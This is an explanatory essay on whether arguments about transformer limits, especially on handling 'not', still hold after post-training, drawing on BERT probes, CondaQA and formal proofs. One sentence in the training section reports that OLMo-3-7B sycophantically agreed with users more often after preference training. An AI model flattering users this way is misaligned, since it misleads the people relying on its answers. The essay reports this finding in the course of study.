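# Do architecture-based arguments about the limits of language models survive post-training?

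## What is an architectural argument, and what does post-training change?

Large language models are neural networks that produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Nearly all of them use some version of the transformer, a design that a team centred on Google published in 2017. Researchers and critics have often made architectural arguments about these models, which are inferences from a model's layers, attention, input units or output format to something it cannot do. One such argument is that a model cannot count the letters in a word because it takes in text as chunks rather than letters. But the models people use today have also gone through post-training, which is all the training that comes after learning to predict text. Whether architectural arguments still hold for these models has to be settled case by case. The word "not" is a good main case because researchers have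 tested models on it from 2019 to late 2026.

Suppose a model answers "Madrid" both to "What is the capital of Spain?" and to "What is not the capital of Spain?" *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of eight recent models repeated its answer in this way on between 37 and 71 percent of the questions it had first answered correctly. The design would be at fault if the network had no means of combining "not" with the rest of a question. But a network whose design allowed this could fail in the same way if training didn't find a way to do it, or if the training text gave it little reason to learn. It could also have learned the meaning of "not" and still repeat the answer because a stronger habit overrides what it learned. These failures look alike from outside, so telling them apart requires knowing what the design fixes and what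 training sets.

### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

A separate program first cuts the text into tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training. This is the token's embedding. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, write the starting vector at position $i$ as the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its place in the sequence. (Many newer models bring in position during the attention step instead.)

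The vectors then pass through a fixed stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention, the part that moves information between positions, computes three new vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, which gives a score for each, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and returns the average of the values under those weights. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, put the whole step in one line:

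$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values for all positions, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key. Softmax turns scores into weights by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing the results by their sum. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops vectors with many entries from producing scores so large that training makes little progress.

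Suppose that at the end of "What is not the capital of Spain?" the weights are 0.6 on "Spain", 0.3 on "capital" and 0.1 on "not". The result is 0.6 times the value vector of "Spain", plus 0.3 times that of "capital", plus 0.1 times that of "not". The formula adds in "not" the same way as the other words, and nothing marks it as an operator that reverses the rest. This is a reason to suspect that the design handles negation poorly, but it doesn't prove it, because a layer computes several such averages in parallel (the original model had eight of these "heads"), and the weights depend on the content, so a "not" that one layer picks up can change what the next layer attends to.

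The second part of each layer, the feed-forward network, works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, sets every negative number in the result to zero and multiplies by another matrix. Setting negative numbers to zero lets the network respond to a combination, such as "capital" together with "not", in a way that no fixed weighted sum could.

Both parts add their output to the vector they started from and leave the old content in place. The running total is called the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, write the final vector of a model with $L$ layers as

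$$h_{L+1}=E+\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(A_i+M_i\right)$$

where $E$ is the embedding and $A_i$ and $M_i$ are what attention and the feed-forward network contribute at layer $i$ (the symbols here are simplified). One layer can therefore push towards "Madrid" while another pushes away from it, and the outcome depends on the total.

A final matrix converts the last vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The gap between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. If "Madrid" leads "Paris" by 6, it is about 400 times as likely; if it leads by 1, it is about 2.7 times as likely. Adding "not" could shrink the lead from 6 to 1, which is a large shift in the right direction, but "Madrid" would still be more likely. Negation sensitivity refers to this kind of shift, whether or not the top answer changes.

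Each run through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one prediction of the next token. A model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini generates text by adding the predicted token to the text and running again. These models are decoders, which means that during attention a mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it.

Much of the early evidence about negation comes from encoders, which have no such mask. The best known is Google's BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15 percent of the tokens in each training passage, hid most of them, and trained the network to recover the originals from the words on both sides. An encoder of this type fills in blanks, as in "Madrid is not the capital of ___". Devlin and colleagues describe the smaller BERT and the first GPT as nearly identical in architecture apart from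 the mask, so a lesson from one may well apply to the other. However, BERT stops after filling in the blank, while a decoder can keep writing.

Current models also don't all share one design. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) combines attention with recurrent layers, which carry a running summary from token to token, and includes proofs that the combination can express tasks that neither can express alone. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the eight models that repeated "Madrid"-style answers, mixes standard attention with a linear variant. A theorem about the pure transformer does not automatically apply to either model.

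### What each stage of training changes

The design determines which computations a model can carry out, and the weights, the numbers in its matrices, determine which of those it does carry out. Training adjusts the weights.

Developers first pre-train the network, adjusting its weights on huge amounts of varied text so that it predicts each next token better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the result a base model. A base model continues text rather than answering questions. Given "What is the capital of Italy?", it may produce more quiz questions because, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, one quiz question usually follows another in the training data. A wrong continuation is therefore weak evidence about what the model could do if it were answering the question.

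Instruction tuning, the usual next stage, trains the model to imitate examples of instructions paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then rewards outputs that people prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied both to OpenAI's GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations of good answers. The contractors also ranked alternative outputs for another 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict those rankings. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the fine-tuned model's weights towards outputs that the reward model scored highly. Labellers preferred the post-trained model to plain GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons. Both models had 175 billion weights and the same architecture,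 so the whole difference came from the fine-tuning.

Training on human preferences does not reliably teach a model logic. Nguyen, Goebel and colleagues (2023) argue in *A negation detection assessment of GPTs* that RLHF optimises for user satisfaction, so it will do little for consistency if most users don't care about it. Preference training can also make a failure worse. The open model OLMo-3-7B sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after the preference stage, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

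Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the human judge with a program. The model attempts a mathematics problem or writes code, and the program checks whether the answer matches or the tests pass. The reward depends on the result, so training favours whatever intermediate text makes a correct result more likely. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) mentions GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, as a way to draw out deeper, multi-step thinking. Models trained this way tend to write much more before answering.

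All these stages change the weights, and the last can greatly change how much a model writes. None of them adds a layer or replaces the attention formula, and the tokens stay the same except for a few markers that developers may add to structure a dialogue. So if no setting of the weights would compute a function in one forward pass, post-training cannot make the network compute it in one pass.

### Four claims that often pass for one

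"Language models cannot handle negation" can mean at least four things, and the evidence that would refute it differs for each.

In the strictest sense, it means that the network cannot represent the function, meaning that no setting of the weights computes it. Theorists usually make such claims about inputs of every length because, as Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson point out in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), a large enough model could memorise a table of answers for any fixed length. A single set of weights that computes the function refutes the claim, whether somebody builds it by hand or training finds it. Yoon and colleagues have come close to finding such weights for short questions like the one about Spain. Without changing the architecture of Gemma 3-12B, an open model from Google, they trained it further on negated questions, with larger corrections where the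 model had been more confident of its original answer. The answer change rate, which is the share of correctly answered questions whose answer changes under negation, rose from 58 to 97 percent on the kind of question used in training and from 47 to 85 percent on five other benchmarks.

However, fine-tuning can change a model's answers without teaching it to understand the question. Standard fine-tuning also took Gemma to 97 percent, but afterward about nine in ten of its replies within a typical answer category were identical. A model that has learned to say "Paris" whenever a question contains "not" and "capital" will answer correctly unless the question is about France. Yoon and colleagues' method kept most of the original variety, so its results are much better evidence that the architecture can handle such questions.

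Some might accept that suitable weights exist but argue that training will not find them. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, notes that a solution can exist without being found. The standard example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Some theories classify parity as easy for transformers. But when Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers on it, the networks failed to fit even their training examples, which suggests that the problem lies in the search for weights. One explanation is that changing any digit changes the answer, and the weights that compute such sensitive functions lie in narrow, isolated regions that gradual adjustment easily misses.

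A successful training run from an ordinary starting point refutes a claim of this type if the model also succeeds on new and preferably longer examples, while failed runs can only make the claim more plausible. In their tests on longer inputs, Altabaa and colleagues tried three model sizes and nine ways of encoding position, and found that different tasks needed different encodings. A failure under one setup may therefore disappear under another.

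Another claim is that the training data or objective does not teach the function. Nguyen and colleagues cite research which found that common language-understanding datasets contain few negations, and that a model can often ignore those and still be marked correct. Ouyang and colleagues note that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. A model that handled negation well after training on that data and objective alone would refute the claim. The Gemma experiment tested the claim another way, by keeping the design and changing the data, and the failure mostly went away. The goal of predicting the next token is part of training, and reinforcement learning replaces it with a different goal, although people often present this claim as a fact about architecture ("it only predicts the next word").

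The most modest reading is that this trained model does not do it by default. An ordinary test with ordinary prompts can refute that claim, and most reported failures establish only that claim. The model may still have the ability. Zhou and colleagues tested six models with downloadable weights on pairs of prompts that differed only by a negation. The negation shifted the balance between two candidate answers in the right direction in more than 95 percent of pairs, but the correct answer ranked higher on only 45 to 58 percent of the negated prompts. Disabling attention in the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B raised its score from 50.5 to 67.8 percent without retraining. A mechanistic argument uses findings like these, about the computation inside a particular trained model, to infer how that model will behave. It can reveal an ability that a test of outputs misses, but it may not hold for the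 next model, or for the same one after more training.

If no setting of a model's weights computes a function, then no training method or data can produce a model that computes it in a single pass. The reverse does not follow, since a model can also fail because of its default behavior, its training data, or what its training was able to find. Architectural arguments go wrong most easily when they infer a limit of the design from an observed failure. Post-training is well suited to overturning claims about defaults and data, and it sometimes overturns claims about what training can find.

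### One forward pass and a deployed model

The architectural limits described so far apply to a single forward pass. Because the number of layers is fixed, a pass can perform only a limited number of computations in sequence, however long the input. A decoder can get around this by generating intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, and using it as input for its answer. Kolaitis and Sengupta define this process as repeated application of one function. The model maps the text to a token, the token is added to the text, and the same model runs on the longer text. Transformers with this ability are provably more powerful than those without it.

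For example, a model can find the parity of the string 1011 by writing the running result after each digit: odd, odd, even, odd. Each step needs only the previous result and the next digit, which one pass can easily handle, and the number of passes grows with the length of the string. The model's weights and layers stay the same. Altabaa and colleagues note that, in theory, a transformer can simulate any computation given enough intermediate steps. They switched reasoning off in their main test of five large pretrained models because the theories they were testing describe a single pass.

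The theoretical result does not guarantee that a given model will write the right steps, or enough of them. That depends on training. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks affects architectural arguments mainly by training the model to spread its work over many forward passes, while the limits of each pass stay the same. Tools further extend what a model can do. If it can run code, it can compute parity with a one-line program, and only has to recognise that it should write one.

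A deployed model is a post-trained model together with whatever written reasoning and tools its developer provides. When asked the question about Spain, it may first write that the capital is Madrid, so any other city will do. Later passes can then read the answer to avoid from the text, and no longer have to recall it and reject it at the same time. This isn't possible in a test that requires an immediate one-word reply, so the same weights can fail that test and pass one that lets the model write first.

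## How did early language models fail on "not"?

Researchers first tested BERT on negation in 2019, within about a year of its release, and their tests allowed only an immediate one-word reply. They gave BERT a sentence with a blank and looked at which words it rated most probable. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) used the sentence "A robin is not a ___." The larger of BERT's two versions ranked "robin" first and "bird" second. Without "not", it ranked "bird" first and "robin" second.

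### A test borrowed from brain research

The robin sentences come from an experiment on people. In *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983) showed volunteers sentences such as "A sparrow is not a vehicle" one piece at a time and recorded electrical activity at the scalp. *Dogs Cannot Bark* reports that the volunteers had less than a second to judge each sentence true or false. The researchers were interested in the N400, a response that comes about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word fits poorly with what came before.

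The larger response came from false endings in sentences without "not" and from true endings in sentences with it. "A sparrow is not a vehicle" is true, but "vehicle" still produced a larger response than a matching word such as "bird". The early response depended on whether the two nouns belonged together, and "not" did not affect it. Fischler and colleagues concluded that people take in the idea that a sparrow is a vehicle before they process the "not".

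Ettinger picked this experiment because the N400 misses something that people do use when they fill in a blank without time pressure. A model that relies mainly on which words go together should fail in the same place. The test pairs 18 nouns with a matching and a mismatching category, each with and without "not", which makes 72 sentences. "A robin is not a" has countless true endings, so Ettinger did not score BERT's top prediction there. BERT passed a negative item if

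$$P(\text{tree}\mid\text{A robin is not a})>P(\text{bird}\mid\text{A robin is not a})$$

Both versions of BERT, with 110 million and 340 million weights, gave the true ending the higher probability in all 18 affirmative sentences and in none of the 18 negative ones. BERT did handle other small words well. After "A hammer is not an", the larger version's top five predictions all began with a vowel ("object", "instrument", "axe", "animal" and "artifact").

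The result shows that "not" never reversed BERT's ranking, but it doesn't show whether BERT was sensitive to negation at all. "Not" could have narrowed the gap between "bird" and "tree" while leaving "bird" ahead.

### How often the answer stayed the same

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested models on a much larger set of 42,867 negated sentences. They made these by inserting "not" or a similar word into fill-in-the-blank facts from the LAMA collection, such as "The theory of relativity was developed by ___", mostly by editing the templates by hand. They then counted how often a model's top prediction was the same for the plain and negated versions. This is close to the reverse of the answer change rate, except that it also counts facts the model originally got wrong.

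| Type of fact | Number of facts | Transformer-XL | ELMo (5.5B) | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata, many subjects sharing one answer | 20,006 | 47% | 89% | 45% |
| Wikidata, many-to-many relations | 13,096 | 44% | 81% | 54% |
| Common sense (ConceptNet) | 2,996 | 32% | 54% | 31% |
| Reworded reading-comprehension questions (SQuAD) | 305 | 47% | 53% | 42% |

ELMo, an older recurrent network rather than a transformer, had the highest overlap on all four types. So the failure can't be due only to transformer attention.

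A changed top prediction did not always mean that a model had understood the negation. For birth dates, BERT-large repeated its top prediction after negation only 0.3 percent of the time, but Kassner and Schütze note that its predictions for the negated sentences were often nonsensical. They therefore also compared the full rankings of possible words, and in most cases the correlation between the plain and negated rankings was above 0.85. As a check, they compared rankings for pairs with different answers, such as "Einstein born in" and "Newton born in". These rankings were usually less similar than those for "Einstein born in" and "Einstein not born in".

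In some of their examples, negation raised the probability of a word it should have ruled out. BERT-large gave "Plato" a probability of about 22 percent in "Platonism is named after ___" and about 79 percent in "Platonism is not named after ___". For "fly", the probability rose from about 61 percent after "Birds can" to about 74 percent after "Birds cannot". But for "Lexus is not owned by ___", BERT-large changed its answer from "Toyota" to "Ferrari", "Fiat" and "BMW", which are all correct. Kassner and Schütze report that the wrong answers to negated sentences were generally somewhat less probable than the answers to plain ones, but no probability cut-off separated the good answers from the bad.

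A single irrelevant word often had more effect than "not". Given "Talk? Birds can ___", BERT-large answered "talk", and given "Microsoft? Lexus is owned by ___", it answered "Microsoft". With the most misleading words, BERT-large lost more than half of its previously correct answers on most sets of facts. This suggests that its predictions depended heavily on associations between content words, which would also explain why it so often gave the same answer with "not" as without it.

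### Could the same network learn negation?

Kassner and Schütze also trained the smaller BERT from scratch on an artificial language in which half the sentences were negative. The language had 200 subjects and ten pairs of opposite adjectives, and every sentence had the form "x is good" or "x is not bad". For 70 percent of the subjects, the model saw both the positive and the negative sentences. For the rest, it saw only one kind, and the researchers tested it on the other. If it had learned that a certain x is good, it should have been able to complete "x is not ___" with "bad".

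The network learned about 90 percent of its training sentences but did not generalise. The main results give its accuracy on unseen sentences as 20 percent, while the appendix has it levelling off around 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. Kassner and Schütze suspected that models did badly partly because ordinary text contains few negative sentences. A shortage of negation can't explain this result, because the training text was evenly balanced. The artificial language was also tiny, with a vocabulary of 349 tokens, so the network could memorise the sentences and may not have needed to learn a rule.

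They then changed the training task, fine-tuning BERT to label whole sentences as true or false, and it labelled every unseen sentence correctly. The false sentences were true ones with "not" added or removed, so BERT had to combine noticing "not" with knowing which adjectives went with which subject, since neither helped by itself. At least in this small language, then, some setting of BERT's weights computes negation, and ordinary training can find it.

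This is good evidence against the strictest architectural claim, but it doesn't show that BERT could handle negation in ordinary English. "Not good" always meant "bad" in the artificial language, but it often doesn't in real English, as Quanta Magazine's *Chatbots Don’t Know What Stuff Isn’t* (2023) pointed out in discussing Kassner's work. Labelling a finished sentence is also a different task from producing the missing word.

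### Negation in whole paragraphs

*CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) tested negation in real prose. Its dataset has 14,182 questions about Wikipedia passages and covers more than 200 ways of expressing negation, including "never", "without", "a lack of" and prefixes such as the "il" in "illegal". Paid workers chose a passage and rewrote it in three ways. The first rewrite changed the wording but kept the meaning, for example by replacing "uncommon" with "rare", the second changed what the negation applied to, and the third removed the negation. The workers then wrote questions about what the negated statement implied and answered them for the original passage and all three rewrites.

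One passage describes the making of a Martin Scorsese film. In one version, the actor Joe Pesci was famous before he took his role, and in another he "had not achieved fame". The question is whether the writers could have tailored the character to Pesci's on-screen charisma, hoping he would accept the part. The answer is yes for the first version and no for the second.

The researchers reported accuracy over all questions and also "consistency", the share of questions that a model answered correctly for all four versions of the passage. The table gives some of their results. "Fine-tuned" means trained on the dataset's own training questions, and "few examples" means that the prompt included eight or nine solved questions.

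| Who or what answered | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| People | 91.9% | 81.6% |
| UnifiedQA-v2-3B, fine-tuned | 73.3% | 42.2% |
| text-davinci-002, few examples and chain of thought | 66.3% | 27.3% |
| text-davinci-002, few examples | 60.9% | 20.3% |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 54.1% | 13.6% |
| GPT-3, few examples | 52.4% | 5.2% |
| Always answering "No" | 47.8% | 1.4% |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 46.3% | 2.2% |

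The best model, UnifiedQA, is a transformer that its developers had already trained on 20 other question-answering datasets. It trailed people by about 19 points in accuracy and 39 in consistency. The consistency gap is larger partly because consistency requires getting all four versions right. A model with 73 percent accuracy and randomly scattered errors would do that only about 29 percent of the time, and UnifiedQA did better.

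Other results point more directly to trouble with negation. Ravichander and colleagues took questions that UnifiedQA had answered correctly about a passage and asked them again about a version in which the negation applied to something else. The model was right again 91 percent of the time when the correct answer stayed the same, but only 63 percent of the time when it changed. They also examined 1,080 pairs of passages in which removing the negation changed the correct answer, and UnifiedQA changed its own answer in 44 percent of them. They took this as a sign that models were sensitive to negation "to some extent", in contrast to the findings of 2019.

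However, CondaQA is also a hard reading test. One passage mentions that bloodletting was unknown in Rome, and the question is whether doctors there would regularly have performed it. A model has to infer that doctors can't practise a procedure they don't know. UnifiedQA was right on 76 percent of the original passages and on 71 percent of those from which the workers had removed the negation. If negation had been the main source of its errors, it should have done better on the edited passages. The low scores therefore reflect general weakness in reading and inference as well as trouble with negation.

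The models all share the transformer design, but their consistency ranged from 2 to 42 percent. RoBERTa has essentially BERT's design with more thorough pre-training, and after fine-tuning on the same questions it reached 14 percent consistency, compared with BERT's 2. Text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, improved from 20 to 27 percent when it had to explain its reasoning first, with no change to its weights. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) still used CondaQA as its main test.

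### Does "A robin is not a ..." have a right answer?

Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, argued that the 2019 tests had confused the ability to process "not" with the ability to supply a missing context. People normally deny something only when somebody might believe it or when the denial is useful. "Birds cannot fly" is false as a general statement, but a person looking at an ostrich might sensibly say it. Readers who see the sentence alone supply a default setting, such as a primary-school biology lesson, and judge it false. BERT may have failed to supply that setting even if it could process "not".

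The objection is especially strong for a model trained to predict text. People rarely write "A robin is not a tree", because nobody would think that it was one. The word after "X is not a" is often something that X could be mistaken for, so a good predictor might rate "bird" above "tree" even though "tree" makes the sentence true. But the objection doesn't fully account for the errors. Ettinger put a full stop after the blank, which makes it harder to explain "bird" as the start of a phrase such as "bird of prey". And BERT-large's first choice was "robin", though people have even less reason to write "A robin is not a robin".

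Ettinger's own results gave the objection some support. Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008) had repeated the brain experiment with negations that people might use, such as "Traveling in Baghdad isn't very safe because of the war", and with pointless ones. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *True or False?*, the early brain response distinguished true from false endings when the negation was informative but not when it was pointless. *Informative Use of Negation* notes that some later studies have supported this finding and others have contradicted it.

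When Ettinger tested BERT on sentences from that experiment, it also did far better on the natural ones, such as "Most smokers find that quitting is (not) very ___", where the two endings were "difficult" and "easy". When "not" was present, BERT-large gave the true ending the higher probability in all the natural sentences and in none of the less natural ones. A model that ignored "not" would favour the same word in both versions of a sentence and so be right exactly half the time. BERT-large was right 87.5 percent of the time across both versions of the natural sentences, so "not" reversed its ranking in most of them. But there were only eight such sentences, and BERT may only have learned common phrases such as "not very easy".

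Gubelmann and Handschuh built a larger test in which each item included its own context. A typical item is "Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw. However, she does like to ___." Repeating "draw" is clearly wrong in any setting. To make the wrong answer likely, they first had each model complete "Jessica is a printer and she likes to ___", then used its top prediction as the activity Jessica dislikes. For comparison, they wrote positive versions in which she "tries to draw as often as possible", where repeating "draw" is fine.

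The best model was a RoBERTa fine-tuned on 315,000 sentences from Wikipedia. Across activities of varying probability, it repeated the activity in about 8 percent of the negative items and 52 percent of the positive ones. When the disliked activity was the model's own top prediction, it wrongly repeated that activity almost 14 percent of the time. A BERT-large with the same fine-tuning made this error almost 40 percent of the time, but only about 2 percent of the time when it had originally ranked the activity much lower. So a strong prior association could still override "not" in BERT, and better pre-training of a very similar network reduced the problem.

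In another version of the test, the second sentence was about someone else: Jessica doesn't like to draw, but "Cleopatra does like to ___". The RoBERTa models now repeated the activity about 86 percent of the time, so they had not simply learned to avoid any word that followed "doesn't like to". They were less reliable when a sentence about the weather came between the negation and the blank, and the best model's error rate rose to about 30 percent.

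These results are much better than those of 2019, but they don't isolate the effect of "not". The positive items differ from the negative ones in several words, so the gap between 8 and 52 percent may be partly due to the phrasing. *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) repeated the experiment with stricter controls. Several models that had seemed reasonably sensitive to negation, including BERT-large, failed the controls completely.

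The pragmatic objection therefore limits what the robin test can show more than it excuses BERT's errors. BERT did complete bare negative sentences in ways that made them false, and Kassner and Schütze found the same pattern across thousands of facts. But a sentence that nobody would naturally write is a poor test of whether a model can use "not" at all, and BERT's success on the smokers sentence shows how much the result could depend on the choice of sentence.

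## Why was the failure blamed on the design of the models?

Kassner and Schütze ended their 2019 paper by saying that "further architectural innovations" seemed necessary. They reasoned that truth is all or nothing, while a network's representations vary by degrees. "Newton was born in 1641" and "Newton was born in 1642" produce similar representations, although at most one is true, and adding "not" to a sentence raises the same problem. However, their own fine-tuning experiment suggested that the failure came from training rather than architecture.

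Other researchers gave more specific explanations. Most of these concern how models learn, which post-training can change, rather than how engineers build them.

### Learning a word from its company

The linguist Zellig Harris proposed in 1954 that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts, an idea known as the distributional hypothesis. Jang, Mtumbuka and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *Beyond Distributional Hypothesis*, argue that language models depend on it. From text alone, a model can learn that "boy" and "girl" both refer to young people, since either word might appear in a sentence about cuddling a teddy bear, but it will struggle to learn how they differ. Negation is an extreme case, because almost any statement can be negated and the negated sentence has almost the same context as the original. Jang and colleagues conclude that models can't effectively learn negation from the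 form of text alone.

This claim is about the training data and objective, so they tested it without changing the design of BERT or RoBERTa. They added a training task in which the model decided whether a definition matched a word, using about 150,000 definitions. They then gave the models 3,360 negated sentences to complete. RoBERTa-large's top answer was a known wrong one 15.7 percent of the time before the extra training and 6.6 percent afterward. BERT-large's rate fell only from 13.3 to 11.4 percent, so training on definitions did not reliably fix the problem, but RoBERTa improved without any change to its network.

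The co-occurrence argument, that the words near "not" reveal little about its meaning, works best against older methods such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector based on its neighbours. A transformer learns to predict words from their whole context, so its predictions improve if it learns how "not" changes what comes next. "The shop was open, so we" might continue with "went in", while "The shop was not open, so we" might continue with "went home", even though the two sentences share nearly all their words.

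### Predicting words and judging truth

Ettinger blamed the training objective. She argued that people process language to work out what it means and whether it is true, while a language model uses whatever cues best predict a word. "Not" often makes the next word harder to predict, so such models "may not be equipped" to learn what it implies. She attributed BERT's success on sentences like "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy" to how often such sentences appear in training text.

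A rough calculation shows why the argument is plausible. In training, the usual penalty for a prediction is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word that appeared. Suppose a model learns to raise the probability of "bird" after "A robin is a" from 1 to 50 percent. When "bird" appears, the penalty is lower by $\ln 50$, or about 3.9. Now suppose the model gives "bird" a probability of 30 percent after "A robin is not a", and the text continues with some other word. If the model had ruled out "bird" and shared the 30 percent among the other words in proportion, each would have been $1/0.7$ times as likely. The penalty would then have been lower by only about 0.36, so the negated sentence gives less than a tenth of the incentive.

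But a small incentive suggests that a model will learn negation late, perhaps only with more text or more weights. It doesn't show that the model will never learn it. Some text gives a much larger incentive. If a workbook contains "True or false: a robin is not a bird" and then the answer, predicting the answer well requires judging the statement. As Ettinger says, prediction and understanding are different tasks, but getting better at prediction can require understanding.

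Like the co-occurrence argument, this claim is about training, so it applies less to models whose training has changed. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model that ignores "not" will often lose reward.

### Can a model add its way to "not"?

Another argument starts from how models recall facts. Zhou and colleagues note that many studies of model internals explain an answer as a sum of evidence from separate words. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", "Colosseum" and "country" each contribute to "Italy". This explanation doesn't work for the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". "Amphibian" favours "frog", but "not" can't favour any particular animal, because it can apply to any concept.

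A short proof shows that addition alone isn't enough. Take a model's score for "frog" minus its score for "dog", and suppose that "amphibian" contributes $a$ to this difference, "mammal" contributes $m$ and "not" contributes $n$. The model should prefer "frog" for an amphibian and for something that is not a mammal, and "dog" in the other two cases:

$$a>0,\qquad a+n<0,\qquad m<0,\qquad m+n>0$$

The conditions for "amphibian" require $n$ to be negative, but the conditions for "mammal" require it to be positive. The claim is therefore strictly true for a purely additive model, because no setting of the weights can satisfy both.

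Transformers are not purely additive. Once attention has brought "not" and "amphibian" to the same position, one unit in the feed-forward network can compute $\max(0, A+N-1)$, where $A$ is 1 if "amphibian" is present and $N$ is 1 if "not" is. The result is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Let $a=1$, $m=-1$ and $n=0$, have this unit subtract 2 from the difference, and have a matching unit for "mammal" add 2. The difference is then 1 for "amphibian", −1 for "not amphibian", −1 for "mammal" and 1 for "not mammal", which is right in all four cases. (Long stacks of "not" are harder, since they amount to parity.)

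Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013), in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, had derived a similar impossibility four years before the transformer. They studied models that give each word a vector $v$ for its content and a matrix $M$ for its effect on other words. Two words combine as follows:

$$v_{ab}=M_a v_b+M_b v_a,\qquad M_{ab}=M_a+M_b$$

They wanted negation to keep a word's topic, so that "not blue" would still concern colour, but to reverse and weaken its value, so that "not bad" would be milder than "good". If the matrix $J$ makes this change, "not" must have $M_{\text{not}}=J$ and a content vector of zero. They also wanted "not blue" to affect other words exactly as "blue" does. That requires $M_{\text{not}}+M_{\text{blue}}=M_{\text{blue}}$, so $M_{\text{not}}$ must be zero, which contradicts $M_{\text{not}}=J$.

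The derivation depends on a simplification. Hermann and colleagues started from a model that applied a non-linear function after adding, but they removed the function because they wanted the model to rely on the words' own representations. They asserted that a simple non-linear function wouldn't solve the problem, but their equations cover only the version without one. The result therefore doesn't carry over to transformers, which have non-linear steps in every layer.

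Zhou and colleagues used the additive argument to motivate a search for what models do instead, not as a proof of impossibility, and found that models do combine "not" with the word it negates. The surviving argument is about mechanisms in particular trained models, where simple associations may outweigh the combined meaning. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) makes a claim of this type. It describes negation in the models it tested as "a lexical modifier rather than a logical transformation", and locates the errors deep in their internal representations because neither worked examples in the prompt nor editing of stored facts removed them. Those remedies are much weaker than retraining, so their failure is weak evidence about the design.

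### Two proofs about logic

Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, claim to prove that errors with negation are inevitable. They object that attention gives every token a similar role, whereas in logic "not" operates on the rest of the sentence. Their proof, however, concerns the model's output. If $P$ is a coherent set of beliefs, its probabilities for a statement $\phi$ and its negation $\neg\phi$ must add up to one. A language model's distribution $\mu$ covers every possible string of words, so as long as any other string gets some probability,

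$$\mu(\phi)+\mu(\neg\phi)<1=P(\phi)+P(\neg\phi)$$

Asher and Bhar define a "strong hallucination" as a probability that differs significantly from what any coherent set of beliefs would assign. They add that every logical truth, such as "not both Q and not Q", should have probability one, which is impossible when the probabilities of all strings sum to one.

The inequality is correct, but it compares the chance that a model writes a sentence with the chance that the sentence is true. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is certainly true, yet it makes up a tiny share of what anyone says. A perfect logician who uttered a variety of true sentences would say $\phi$ or $\neg\phi$ only occasionally, and so would count as strongly hallucinating without ever saying anything false. Asking a model a yes-or-no question and comparing its probabilities for the two answers is a better test of what it treats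 as true. Asher and Bhar ran such a test with made-up contexts such as "there was no red car". After fine-tuning on a general question-answering dataset, the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa answered every question correctly. Asher and Bhar suggest that choosing between two exclusive answers approximates the logical meaning of negation in a simple setting.

They also argue that a model will eventually make an error in a long chain of reasoning, because the probability of the whole chain shrinks with each step. If the model gives each correct step a probability of 99 percent, a chain of 100 correct steps has a probability of about 37 percent. But a model that always chose the most probable step would not go wrong, because the correct step would still have a probability of 99 percent each time. A model that chose steps at random according to their probabilities probably would go wrong, as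 would any reasoner with a fixed error rate that never checked its work. The other 1 percent might also belong to other valid steps, in which case choosing one of them would not be an error.

This is the strictest kind of claim, since it is meant to hold for every setting of the weights. It would also apply to any other design that assigns probabilities to strings. If the proof did imply mistakes about "not", no further training, including post-training, could eliminate them.

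Asher and Bhar propose calculating probabilities for positive sentences and then applying the rule for negation from outside the network. In their example, a model gives "Paris" 80 percent, "Toulouse" 15 percent and "Marseille" 5 percent as the capital of France. For "The capital of France is not", the rule changes these to 20, 85 and 95 percent. They add up to 200 percent because each is now the probability that a sentence is true, not that a word comes next. On two datasets that test what follows from negated sentences, the rule raised Llama 2-7B's accuracy from 43 to 72 percent and from 71 to 80 percent. But training alone also helped with negation. On 51 of Kassner and Schütze's examples, RoBERTa-large originally gave the same answer with and without "not" 32 times. Fine-tuning on question answering reduced this to 10, and the rule reduced it to zero.

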